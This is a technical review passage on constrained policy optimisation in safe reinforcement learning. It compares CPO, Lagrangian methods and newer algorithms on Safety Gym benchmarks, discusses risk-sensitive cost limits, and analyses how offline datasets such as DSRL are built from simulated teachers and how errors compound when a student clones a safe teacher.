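The 18 tasks combine three robots, three jobs and two levels of difficulty. The robots are the small Point robot described earlier, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. The jobs are reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box, with either a few or many unsafe objects nearby. Ray and colleagues used the usual cost limit of 25 per episode and trained every algorithm three times on each task, for 10 million steps with Point and the car and 100 million with Doggo. For comparison, they ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that ignores cost, and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO.

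The safety score is the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds the limit, divided by the same excess for plain PPO. A policy within the limit scores 0, and plain PPO scores 1. CPO averaged 0.593, compared with 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian. On a task where plain PPO has a cost of 65 per episode, 40 above the limit, a score of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 49. With the Doggo robot, CPO scored 1.065, slightly worse than plain PPO, which ignores cost.

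The Lagrangian policies gave up a lot of reward to stay near the limit. CPO earned 78% of plain PPO's reward, compared with 33% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 24% for PPO-Lagrangian. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward. A student can learn little from a robot that stays safe by hardly moving. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and caution that each algorithm might do better with other settings. Even so, Achiam writes in his thesis that he recognised CPO's limitations through Safety Gym and turned to Lagrangian methods with better controllers as a result.

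Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with new code and the same cost limit of 25, and their results are less one-sided. On 20 navigation tasks, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the limit in 12, and PPO-Lagrangian in 6. On six tasks where robots run under a speed limit, CPO never exceeded the cost limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in two and PPO-Lagrangian in one. The table shows the normalised cost for a selection of tasks, where a value above 1 is over the limit.

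| Task | Plain PPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 1.93 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| Car, goals | 2.38 | 1.63 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Racing car, goals | 4.26 | 2.58 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Ant, buttons | 4.42 | 4.01 | 1.95 | 0.86 |
| Racing car, circle | 15.87 | 0.81 | 2.18 | 1.90 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 38.42 | 0.01 | 2.38 | 0.76 |

Costs also varied more during training on the navigation tasks, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the randomness of those tasks. CPO's cost stayed closer to the limit than PPO-Lagrangian's, which spent more of training both far above and far below it. An algorithm that looks better during training can therefore look worse at the end.

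The choice of software matters almost as much as the choice of algorithm. Ji and colleagues compared three code libraries on four of the navigation tasks. CPO exceeded the limit in all 12 combinations of library and task, but on the Point robot's goal task its normalised cost was 1.10 in one library and 2.05 in another. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 4 of the 12 combinations, and its normalised cost never went above 1.29.

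CPO has done better on narrower problems. Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot hand to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The hand incurred a cost whenever it strayed outside a cylinder around the straight line to the ball. With each of the three cost limits they tried, CPO held the cost at the limit through most of training. In 500 test episodes afterwards, the hand trained with CPO left the cylinder less often than one trained with TRPO. Training started from a policy cloned from 25 human demonstrations, so the hand did not have to learn to reach the ball from scratch.

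### A claim that trust-region methods often break the limit

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that trust-region methods such as CPO often produce policies that exceed the limit during training. They designed their algorithm, FCPO, to prevent this.

Their measurements support the claim only in part. With a cost limit of 25, CPO's final policy exceeded the limit in four of eight tasks and FCPO's in two. One of CPO's four results may be an error, because the reported rewards, costs and spreads are identical to those of a different algorithm. In the other three, CPO exceeded the limit by a small amount, with mean costs of 26.45, 26.67 and 30.33. FCPO had higher costs than CPO on both goal-reaching tasks. Sun and colleagues also say that CPO's training was stable and that its cost rarely exceeded the limit after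 early exploration. FCPO's advantage in reward is clearer. On a task with a swimming robot, it earned 147 and CPO earned 39.

FCPO replaces CPO's cost constraint with a penalty inside the trust region. Writing $L(\pi)$ for the predicted reward and $L_C(\pi)$ for the predicted cost, each update solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; L(\pi) - \sigma \max\left(0,\; L_C(\pi) - d\right) \quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^{\pi_k}}\left[D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)[s]\right] \le \delta$$

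The penalty applies only to predicted cost above the limit. If the weight $\sigma$ is large enough, the best policy is the same as in the original constrained problem. The update always has a solution, so FCPO needs no separate recovery step.

In the two-parameter example used to explain CPO's update, FCPO's step loses less predicted reward than CPO's but reduces the cost slightly less. The cost starts 0.4 above the limit. CPO's recovery step lowers predicted reward by 0.141 and leaves the cost 0.117 above the limit. With $\sigma = 2$, FCPO's objective gives the step $(-0.089, -0.179)$, which lowers predicted reward by 0.089 and leaves the cost 0.132 above the limit.

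Sun and colleagues prove that violations never grow from one update to the next, but only for an idealised version of their algorithm that takes very small steps. The practical algorithm uses a trust region, so its worst-case bound has the same slack as CPO's.

### Why the cost ends up above the limit

Several kinds of error can push a policy over its limit. The first may be present before training begins, because CPO usually starts from a network with random parameters. If the initial policy is far over the limit, CPO has to start with recovery steps. In the two-parameter example, a recovery step lowers the predicted cost by at most 0.283, so a policy that starts 4 above the limit would need 14 of them. Before each one, CPO has to collect a batch of episodes with a policy that is over the limit. Starting from a cloned policy, as Jain and colleagues did, can shorten this phase, but it requires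 someone to supply demonstrations.

The next source of error is sampling noise. In Safety Gym, each batch for the Point robot contained 30 episodes. Sun and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 26 in the cost of CPO's policy on a similar goal task, which gives the mean of 30 episodes a standard error of $26/\sqrt{30} \approx 4.7$. A policy with a true cost of 29 would appear within the limit about one time in five, and the next update could raise its cost further.

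In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared 11 algorithms, including CPO, and none came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks. Wagner et al. suspect causes common to all the algorithms, particularly noisy gradient estimates and costs that are zero at most steps.

CPO relies on a second neural network to predict how much cost is still to come from each state. If the network underestimates the danger in some part of the environment, actions that lead there seem safer than they are, and training makes them more likely. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this problem, and one version of its method modifies CPO by adding an "intrinsic" cost to the environment's own cost.

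It is unclear how much of the excess comes from this network. Wagner and colleagues tested their algorithm with and without a learned predictor, and the version without one was safer but earned less reward. A small change to one setting made the two versions about equal in safety and reward, so the predictor was probably not the main obstacle for that algorithm.

CPO treats cost as a linear function of the network's parameters. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) note in *CSPO* that the resulting error is proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts the error to a quarter. Some error remains at practical step sizes, and Ji and colleagues say it occasionally leads to inappropriate updates.

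Lagrangian methods face most of these errors too, yet they stayed close to the limit in Safety Gym, probably because of how they set the multiplier. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and approximation errors make every predicted cost 5 too low. CPO picks an update with a predicted cost of 25, but the true cost is 30. It measures 30 in the next round, picks another update with a predicted cost of 25, and ends up at 30 again. A Lagrangian multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above 25, so it eventually makes up for the error, whatever the cause. CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update, so a persistent error goes uncorrected.

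This explanation fits the Safety Gym results better than it fits the later results. In tests by Ji and colleagues, TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on as many navigation tasks as CPO did, although by less on average.

### What "safe during training" means

For CPO, "safe during training" means only that the average cost of each successive policy tends to stay near the limit. *ProSh* (2025) points out that no formal guarantee covers any single update, even late in training. Belouadah and colleagues propose measuring how often policies break the limit over the whole of training and how long a policy takes to get back within it.

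A training run that never breaks the limit can still include many unsafe steps. A limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 allows the Point robot 250,000 steps in hazards over 10 million steps of training, and allows Doggo 2.5 million over its longer training. Ray and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, because such algorithms have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. CPO cannot achieve the ideal OpenAI described, a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

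The teacher's safety matters most when it trains on a physical machine. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such systems often need separate safeguards during both training and use.

Anyone building a dataset needs to know the finished teacher's cost, which the last batch of training episodes estimates poorly. With the same standard deviation of 26, a test of 500 episodes would reduce the standard error to about 1.2. The test should also run the policy as the builder will record it, because researchers often switch off the randomness in a policy's actions after training. When Sun and colleagues did so, FCPO's reward on one task rose from about 47 to 96. The cost can change too, so a policy that met its limit during training may exceed it once the randomness is off.

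### What an average leaves uncovered

Suppose a thorough test finds that the teacher's mean cost is exactly 25. The teacher meets its limit, but its costs could follow a harsher version of Tetteh and Fleming's example, with no cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 250 in the other 10%:

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 250 = 25$$

CPO's objective gives this policy no worse a score than one that costs 25 every time and earns the same reward.

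Maximising reward can even encourage such a pattern. In most layouts, the robot might be able to avoid the hazards with a short detour, but in a few, the hazards might lie directly between the robot and its goals, so that driving through them earns much more reward. The policy would then earn the most reward by saving its average allowance of 25 for those few layouts.

Rare, high-cost episodes are also hard to detect. A batch of 30 episodes from the 90/10 policy contains three of them on average, but about 18% of batches contain one or none. In those batches the measured mean cost is at most 8.3, so the policy appears well within its limit.

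Real policies can behave much like this. On a task where the Point robot runs in a circle, Sun and colleagues measured a mean cost of 15.02 for CPO, comfortably within the limit, with a standard deviation of 59.23. Since costs cannot be negative, these two figures imply a minimum for the most expensive episode:

$$\max C \;\ge\; \frac{15.02^2 + 59.23^2}{15.02} \approx 249$$

So at least one episode had a cost of about ten times the limit. Wagner and colleagues reported a milder case. On a difficult goal task, CPO's policy completed 86% of episodes without cost, and its mean cost was 9.3. The other 14% must therefore have averaged about 66. They trained the policy with a limit of zero, but its mean would also have satisfied the usual limit of 25.

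### Stricter limits

One alternative is to limit the probability of an over-limit episode. For a permitted probability $\beta$, this *chance constraint* requires

$$P\left(C(\tau) > d\right) \le \beta$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the 90/10 policy fails because 10% of its episodes are over the limit. Equivalently, the 95% *quantile* of cost, which 95% of episodes do not exceed, must be at most $d$. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this quantile form. One version of its method keeps CPO's trust region and update but replaces the limit on expected cost with one based on a quantile.

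*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) takes its name from an inequality that bounds the probability of a high cost using only the mean and the variance. The 90/10 policy has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 75. Cantelli's inequality then gives

$$P(C \ge 250) \le \frac{75^2}{75^2 + 225^2} = 0.1$$

which is exactly right in this case. For most other policies the bound is higher than the true probability, so a limit based on it would be cautious.

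A chance constraint ignores how bad the over-limit episodes are. If a robot spends the whole of 4% of its episodes in a hazard, at a cost of 1,000 each, it passes the 5% test. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) deals with this by averaging the cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_{1-u}(C)\, du \;\le\; d$$

Here $q_{1-u}(C)$ is the cost that a share $1-u$ of episodes do not exceed. For the 90/10 policy, the worst 10% of episodes average 250 and the worst 20% average 125. A policy that meets a CVaR limit also has a mean cost within $d$, and at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its episodes exceed $d$. But a CVaR limit needs more data, because the worst tenth of a batch of 30 episodes is only three episodes.

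Yinlam Chow and others proposed a Lagrangian method for training under such limits in 2015. Achiam and colleagues describe it as improving the policy on a combination of reward and risk while learning how much weight to give the risk.

The third approach drops totals and sets a limit at every state. Ray and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[c(s,a)\right] \le d \quad \text{for every state } s$$

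where $d$ now limits the cost of a single step. With $d = 0$, the robot may never enter a hazard. This may be impossible to satisfy from some states, for example when the robot is already moving too fast to stop.

The table shows the results of all these tests for three policies. The average, chance and CVaR tests use a limit of 25, and the last test allows no cost in any state.

| Episode costs | Mean at most 25 | At most 5% of episodes over 25 | Worst 10% average at most 25 | No cost in any state |
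|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 every time | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 0 in 90%, 250 in 10% | passes | fails (10%) | fails (250) | fails |
| 0 in 96%, 1,000 in 4% | fails (40) | passes | fails (400) | fails |

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO to train policies that never incur cost. At each update, the algorithm finds the largest reduction in predicted cost possible within the trust region and requires the update to achieve only part of it, normally three quarters. The rest of the step can be used to increase reward.

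They introduced this slack because CPO with a limit of zero tends to become safe but useless. On the difficult goal task, CPO's policy had a reward of −1.5, meaning that on balance the robot moved away from its goals. On another task, CPO's updates often pointed away from higher reward, which suggests that it spent much of its training on recovery steps and may explain the poor result. SB-TRPO earned a reward of 2.4 on the goal task, but only 68% of its episodes were free of safety violations, compared with 86% for CPO. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when such a policy is used.

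Zero cost is more realistic on simpler tasks. For a hopping robot under a speed limit, CPO's final policy incurred no cost in any episode and had a slightly higher reward than SB-TRPO's.

### Harms and environments outside the limit

Even the strictest of these limits does not cover some harms in Safety Gym. The easier goal task contains a vase as well as hazards, but hitting the vase adds no cost, so a policy could knock it over in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. The easier box-pushing task has a pillar that the robot can also hit without cost. Ji and colleagues acknowledge a larger omission in their own benchmark, which does not fully include the safety requirements of people working alongside machines.

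A measured cost also depends on the environment, because it is an average over the layouts that the simulator generates. A robot that averages 25 steps in hazards where hazards are sparse may have a very different cost where they are dense, even with the same policy. Ray and colleagues suggest studying this kind of change by training a robot on the easier version of a task and then moving it to the harder one.

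Moving from simulation to a physical machine is a bigger change. Ji and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to complex real-world uses. Jain and colleagues argue that their constraint could make training on real robots safer, but they tested the hand only in simulation and left the physical version for later work.

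## Why are such policies used to generate datasets, and what do the datasets contain?

Few teachers of this kind ever leave the simulator. For someone building a dataset, that is mostly an advantage.

### The appeal of a simulated teacher

Simulated episodes cost little to collect, and collisions in them injure no one. Liu and colleagues collected more than 75,000 episodes in simulators, including crashes and speeding that would be irresponsible to stage with real vehicles.

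Researchers also choose the policy's cost limit, which they cannot set for human drivers. To compare a cautious teacher with a bold one, they can train one policy with a limit of 10 and another with a limit of 80, and keep everything else the same.

The simulator computes the cost, so every recorded step has a cost label. Such labels are hard to get elsewhere. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, cite surgical robots, whose safety constraints are difficult to define, and chatbots, whose toxicity is difficult to assess. They argue that marking a whole episode as undesirable is easier than assigning a cost to each step.

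A simulator also makes it easy to score the student, because student and teacher can attempt the same task under the same conditions. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) reports each student's reward as a percentage of its teacher's. With a log of human driving, researchers usually cannot put the original driver through the same situations again.

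Being able to score students in a simulator can make offline learning look better than it would be in practice. Liu and colleagues wanted to see what each learning algorithm could achieve, so they tuned it by running trained students in the simulator and keeping the settings that worked best. Someone with only a log of real driving would have to tune without such trials, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is an open research problem.

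The arrangement is also somewhat circular, because anyone with a simulator good enough to train a safe teacher could use the teacher and skip the student. The datasets are therefore more useful for testing than for producing finished controllers. Researchers can use them to find out which offline algorithms work before applying them to real records, for which there may be no adequate simulator.

### How Liu and colleagues built DSRL

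Several of the studies discussed below take their data from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). Liu and colleagues built this collection because D4RL, the usual benchmark for offline learning, has no explicit safety constraints. DSRL has 38 datasets, one for each task.

| Tasks | Datasets | Episodes | Highest episode cost in each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with the Point robot or a car | 16 | about 40,300 | 100 to 400 |
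| Moving fast under a speed limit, five robots | 5 | about 11,400 | 200 to 300 |
| Running and circling with a ball, car, drone or ant | 8 | about 15,000 | 40 to 200 |
| Driving in traffic | 9 | 9,000 | 50 to 85 |

The pipeline starts with a library of seven training algorithms, including CPO and FOCOPS. Four others are Lagrangian methods that combine a standard reward-maximising algorithm, such as PPO or TRPO, with the multiplier rule of Stooke and colleagues. The last, CVPO, treats the constrained problem as statistical inference.

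Liu and colleagues ran these algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and recorded episodes during training. If the limit rises from 10 to 100 during a run, for example, the policy's behaviour can go from very cautious to very risky, and the recordings include the stages in between.

Liu and colleagues also kept the policies noisy. Each policy picks a preferred action and adds random noise, which training tends to shrink. They did not let the noise's standard deviation fall below $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. At that minimum, roughly a third of motor commands on a scale from −1 to 1 are more than 0.14 away from the preferred one. Without the minimum, a policy might settle into one way of behaving too early and fail to adapt when the limit changes. The noise also makes the episodes more varied, but the recorded behaviour is more erratic than the same policy's would be without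 it.

Liu and colleagues then merged the episodes from all the runs and applied a *density filter*. The filter plots each episode by its total cost and total reward, and discards some episodes where the points are crowded. They also applied it during collection, because storing every episode would have used too much memory.

This filter can greatly change the proportion of unsafe episodes. Suppose a teacher with a cost limit of 25 produces 1,000 episodes. In 900 of them the cost is about 10 and the reward is nearly the same, so they all fall in one small region of the plane. The other 100 have a cost of about 100 but very different rewards, so they are spread over ten regions. The teacher's mean cost is 19, which is within the limit. If the filter keeps at most ten episodes per region, it keeps ten of the cheap episodes and all 100 of the expensive ones. The mean cost in the dataset is then

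$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 100 \times 100}{110} \approx 92$$

The numbers are invented and chosen to make the effect extreme, but any filter that removes a larger share of common behaviour than of rare behaviour makes the rare behaviour look more common than it was. The average cost of a filtered dataset is therefore a poor measure of how safe its teachers were.

The files contain only the state, action, next state, reward and cost, plus two markers for the end of an episode. They do not record the training algorithm, policy or cost limit used for each episode, so a user cannot tell which episodes CPO produced.

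In the nine driving tasks, the teacher may not be a trained policy. Liu and colleagues say the recorded cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule for keeping a distance from the car in front. The researchers varied its settings to make the cars more or less aggressive. The cost in these tasks comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

### What the episodes look like

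Liu and colleagues display each dataset as a *cost-reward plot*. Each dot is one episode, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis, the same plane that the density filter uses. A wide spread of dots means the dataset contains many trade-offs between reward and cost. The upper edge of the cloud shows the highest reward any recorded episode earned at each level of cost.

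In the speed-limit tasks, the upper edge rises from left to right, because robots that break the speed limit more often also get further. The goal, button and pushing tasks show no such clear trend. In some of their random layouts, the way to the goal happens to be clear, so the robot can earn a high reward at no cost whether or not its policy is safe. Liu and colleagues call these starts "lucky". The trade-off remains when they average each policy over many episodes, but a single low-cost episode is weak evidence of a safe teacher.

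Episodes without any cost are rare, at least in the speed-limit tasks. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a student only on such episodes for three of these tasks, with an ant-like robot, a hopping robot and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. Fewer than 3% of the episodes qualified, which was too few, so they used the 20% with the lowest costs instead. Even these had mean costs of 10.46 for the ant, 18.87 for the hopper and 10.79 for HalfCheetah.

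This does not prove that the teachers broke their limits, since a teacher within its limit normally still incurs some cost. Whether an episode exceeds the limit depends on the value the user later sets, using a function that DSRL provides. In all three tasks, the mean cost of the lowest-cost fifth is within the usual limit of 25 but above the limit of 10 that Keswani and colleagues used in their main tests.

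Burnwal and colleagues took high-reward episodes from six DSRL datasets and formed a "preferred" group from the bottom 25% of total cost and a "non-preferred" group from the top 25%. The table shows how far apart the two groups are, with means for five of the tasks.

| Task | Cost, preferred | Cost, non-preferred | Reward, preferred | Reward, non-preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 12.0 | 88.0 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
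| Point robot, buttons | 12.5 | 174.2 | 27.7 | 30.1 |
| Point robot, circle | 12.0 | 255.1 | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 9.9 | 166.6 | 129.0 | 209.9 |
| Ant, speed limit | 16.5 | 221.3 | 1,865 | 2,865 |

(For the sixth task, with a two-legged walking robot, they report a mean cost of 324.7 in the non-preferred group. Liu and colleagues list a maximum of 300 for that dataset, so the two sources disagree.)

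Both groups come from the extremes, so these figures show the range of the data, not its overall balance. They agree with the cost-reward plots. On the goal task, the two groups earned almost the same reward, although one had seven times the cost. The swimmer and the ant earned over 50% more reward in the non-preferred group, so a student that learns to seek reward on those tasks has a strong incentive to copy the unsafe episodes.

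Liu and colleagues deliberately included unsafe behaviour in their datasets to cover as much of the cost-reward plane as possible, so that others can test students under many different limits. Keswani and colleagues also use unsafe episodes, training their student to recognise dangerous states partly from recorded violations. They warn that poor coverage near the boundary between safe and unsafe can make a student either too cautious or unsafe.

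### Final policies, training runs and mixtures

What a dataset reveals about its teacher depends on when it was recorded. If a researcher records a policy only after training ends, all the episodes come from the finished teacher $\pi_T$. Their average cost estimates the teacher's expected cost, so it shows whether the teacher stays within its cost limit. However, the episodes cover a narrow range of behaviour. For example, if a robot always turns early, the dataset has no record of what happens when it turns late.

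Recording the whole training run gives much wider coverage, because it includes every policy from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_K$. The early policies may perform poorly, far exceed the cost limit, or both, so the dataset's average cost can be high even if the final teacher is safe.

A dataset can also combine teachers with different cost limits. If a share $w_i$ of the episodes comes from policy $\pi_i$, the expected mean cost of the dataset is

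$$\bar{C} = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_i}\left[C(\tau)\right]$$

If three teachers have costs exactly equal to their limits of 10, 20 and 40 and contribute equal amounts of data, the mean cost is about 23. That is below a student's limit of 25, even though a third of the data comes from a teacher that exceeds this limit by 60%. DSRL combines recordings from training runs with different limits and then filters them, so its mean cost is not simply the average of those limits.

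Mixtures also create a problem for the student, which usually doesn't know that it has several teachers. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a dataset by a single blended policy,

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\text{number of times the data show action } a \text{ in state } s}{\text{number of times the data show state } s}$$

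Suppose one teacher steers around a hazard, another drives straight through it, and both reach the same spot equally often. The blended policy then drives into the hazard half the time, although neither teacher behaves that way.

Students that try to predict cost also have to estimate how much cost will follow an action, but the recordings show what followed when several different policies were in control. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests that this may bias the estimates, making the penalty on cost too large or too small.

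### Other collections, and how often CPO is the teacher

The clearest case of CPO as a teacher is the dataset that Xu and colleagues made to test their offline algorithm. They used three simulated robots, a hopper, a walker and HalfCheetah, and defined cost as the torque applied to the joints, because high torque wears out motors. For each robot, they trained a safe policy with CPO and a cost limit of 30, and an unsafe policy with PPO. The unsafe policy got more reward but exceeded the limit. Each dataset has two million steps, half from each policy. The limit applies to discounted torque, so it isn't comparable with a limit of 25 steps in a hazard.

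Even here, half the data is unsafe by design. Xu and colleagues say that such mixtures resemble many practical situations, in which agents mostly act safely but sometimes take a risk for a greater benefit. An even split doesn't seem to fit agents that mostly act safely, but it gives the student plenty of high-reward behaviour to learn from.

OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, uses a similar method without CPO. *Offline Algorithms* describes how to train one agent with PPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian, load the version of each saved after 500 rounds of training, and record 500,000 steps from each. The saved agents do not change during recording, so these are final-policy data from two teachers. OmniSafe's tests on circle tasks also used values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for a parameter $\beta$, which controls the proportion of safe episodes. A lower value makes the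 dataset harder because the student has less safe behaviour to learn from.

Imitation studies often need only a few episodes. Shao and colleagues recorded ten for each of 12 tasks, from experts trained by solving a constrained reinforcement-learning problem with an algorithm they don't name. These experts were not safe by the usual standard, a cost of at most 25. Their mean cost was 51.1 on the Point robot's goal task and 196.6 on the car's button task. The first figure is slightly above the roughly 48 that Ji and colleagues measured for a policy trained on reward alone, although the two studies used different versions of the simulator.

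These costs were acceptable in the study because Shao and colleagues assumed that the student has access to the cost of each step but not to the limit. They set the limit at the teacher's average cost, so a student counts as safe if its cost is no higher than the teacher's, even if it spends 51 steps per episode in hazards.

Studies of constraint inference use experts differently. Shao and colleagues describe 2021 work by Malik and others in which the student knows the reward and must infer the constraint from expert episodes. This can work only if the expert already obeys the constraint, so in a simulation someone must first solve the constrained problem.

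| Dataset | Teachers | What CPO contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | CPO and PPO | half of the steps, and all of the safe policy's |
| Liu and colleagues (DSRL) | seven algorithms and a hand-written driver model | an unreported share |
| OmniSafe | PPO and PPO-Lagrangian | nothing |
| Shao and colleagues | an unnamed algorithm for constrained problems | unknown |

Burnwal and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both reused DSRL, so their studies add no evidence about CPO. On this evidence, CPO is used as a teacher only occasionally. Xu and colleagues' data are the only ones that can show much about what students learn from CPO in particular, because DSRL mixes data from different algorithms and CPO's share may be large or small.

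### What simulated teachers leave out

Training does not discourage a simulated teacher from causing harms that its cost function omits, such as knocking over the vase in Safety Gym's easier goal task. A person steering the same robot would probably go around the vase without being told. Human demonstrations can therefore contain information about rules that nobody wrote down, whereas a simulated teacher's demonstrations reflect only the reward and cost that its designer specified, and any errors from training.

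Human behaviour also reflects limits that the observer may not know. Shao and colleagues mention delivery vehicles, whose routes depend on remaining fuel and time as well as on demand. An observer with the right sensors could measure the fuel level and still not know how low the driver is willing to let it fall. The designer of a simulation always knows the limit, even when hiding it from the student.

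The balance of the data is also likely to differ. A company's driving records would presumably be mostly uneventful trips, with a few accidents. DSRL's filter thins out the uneventful part, so DSRL may give a student far more examples of danger than the company could. Liu and colleagues note that real data can be too cautious or too risky, and they provide further filters that imitate this by removing selected regions of the cost-reward plane.

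Real records also contain mistakes made during collection. Another filter simulates these by relabelling a chosen percentage of high-cost episodes as having high reward and low cost. This tests whether a student can cope with false records. However, real errors may not be spread evenly over the unsafe episodes. A faulty sensor might miss the same type of hazard every time, which would teach the student that this hazard is harmless.

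Liu and colleagues warn that relying on three simulators could produce algorithms that suit only those simulators, and they hope the field will move to real-world data. Burnwal and colleagues point to one existing source, records of vehicle accidents and of toxic replies reported by chatbot users. These records show behaviour to avoid, and they accumulate without anyone having to train an unsafe teacher.

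## Is a copy of a safe teacher also safe?

The simplest dataset, without the mixtures and filters described above, consists of recordings of one fully trained teacher that meets its cost limit. A student that clones these recordings can still exceed the limit, because it never copies the teacher perfectly, and a small error can take it into states the teacher never visited.

### From action errors to extra cost

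Achiam and colleagues proved the cost bound behind CPO for any two policies, so it also applies to a teacher $\pi_T$ and a student $\pi_S$:

$$J_C(\pi_S) - J_C(\pi_T) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^{\pi_T},\, a \sim \pi_S}\left[A_C^{\pi_T}(s,a) + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)[s]\right]$$

The average is over the teacher's states, which are the ones in the dataset. The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi_T}$ is the extra cost of a wrong action if the teacher took over immediately afterwards. In practice, the student continues from wherever its error led and may make more errors there, which the second term accounts for.

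CPO's trust region caps the average distance between successive policies during training, but cloning has no such cap on the distance between student and teacher. Cloning reduces this distance by making the recorded actions more probable, which brings the student's action probabilities closer to the teacher's. The distance that remains depends on the amount of data and how well the student's network fits it.

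The dataset provides much less information about $\varepsilon$, the largest average cost advantage of the student's actions in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an average distance of 0.0001, the second term adds about $2\varepsilon$ to the bound, which is harmless if $\varepsilon$ is 1. But the maximum covers every state, including those the teacher never visited, where the student's behaviour is unpredictable. If a wrong action in one of these states can trap the robot in a hazard permanently, $\varepsilon$ is close to 100 and the second term is about 200, twice the highest possible discounted cost.

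A simpler bound avoids $\varepsilon$. It comes from the exact identity behind the inequality, with the teacher and student swapped. If each step costs between 0 and 1,

$$J_C(\pi_S) - J_C(\pi_T) \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^{\pi_T}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)[s]\right]$$

The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound on the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon. At an average distance of 0.0001, the bound is 1 for an effective horizon of 100 steps and 100 for one of 1,000 steps.

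### One error in 10,000 steps

In a hypothetical example, a teacher never incurs any cost, and its student picks the wrong action once in 10,000 steps. That 99.99% accuracy would be excellent for most uses of machine learning. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The student's first error takes it into a hazard that it never learned to leave, so it incurs a cost of 1 on that step and every later step of the episode.

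If $p$ is the chance of an error at each step, the chance that the student has made one by step $t$ is $1-(1-p)^t$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the expected extra cost is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(1-(1-p)^t\right) \approx \frac{p\,T^2}{2}$$

where the approximation holds when errors are rare. For $p = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the exact sum is about 48, nearly twice a limit of 25. Most episodes contain no error and cost nothing, but 9.5% contain one, and those cost about 509 on average.

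The square appears because a longer episode gives the student more chances to go wrong and more time to incur cost afterwards. With episodes of 2,000 steps and the same error rate, the extra cost is about 187, almost four times as high.

The table shows how the error rate affects episodes of 1,000 steps. The last column assumes a milder case, in which the student leaves the hazard after 20 steps.

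| Chance of an error per step | Episodes with an error | Extra cost, no recovery | Extra cost, recovery after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 48 | 2 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 4.9% | 25 | 1 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 2.0% | 10 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 5 | 0.2 |

Without recovery, keeping the extra cost to 10 requires an error rate of about 1 in 50,000. If errors are independent, the student must match the teacher on about 150,000 held-out steps, or 150 complete episodes, without an error before a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

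### A margin for the student's errors

A teacher trained with CPO usually leaves no margin for these errors, because its average cost tends to settle at the limit. A student with the same limit then exceeds it if cloning adds any cost.

One remedy is to give the teacher a stricter cost limit than the student. If the teacher trains with a limit of 15 and the student's limit is 25, cloning can add up to 10 to the cost without breaking the student's limit. In the example, that allows the student one error in 50,000 steps, whereas a teacher at 25 would allow none.

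The margin depends on the teacher's measured cost, which may be well above the limit used in training. If CPO exceeded a limit of 15 by the same proportions as in the goal-task tests by Ji and colleagues, the Point robot's teacher would have a cost of 16.5 and the racing car's teacher a cost of about 39, which is over the student's limit. Measurement error reduces the margin further. The standard error calculated earlier for a test of 500 episodes was 1.2, so allowing for two standard errors takes 2.4 off a margin of 10.

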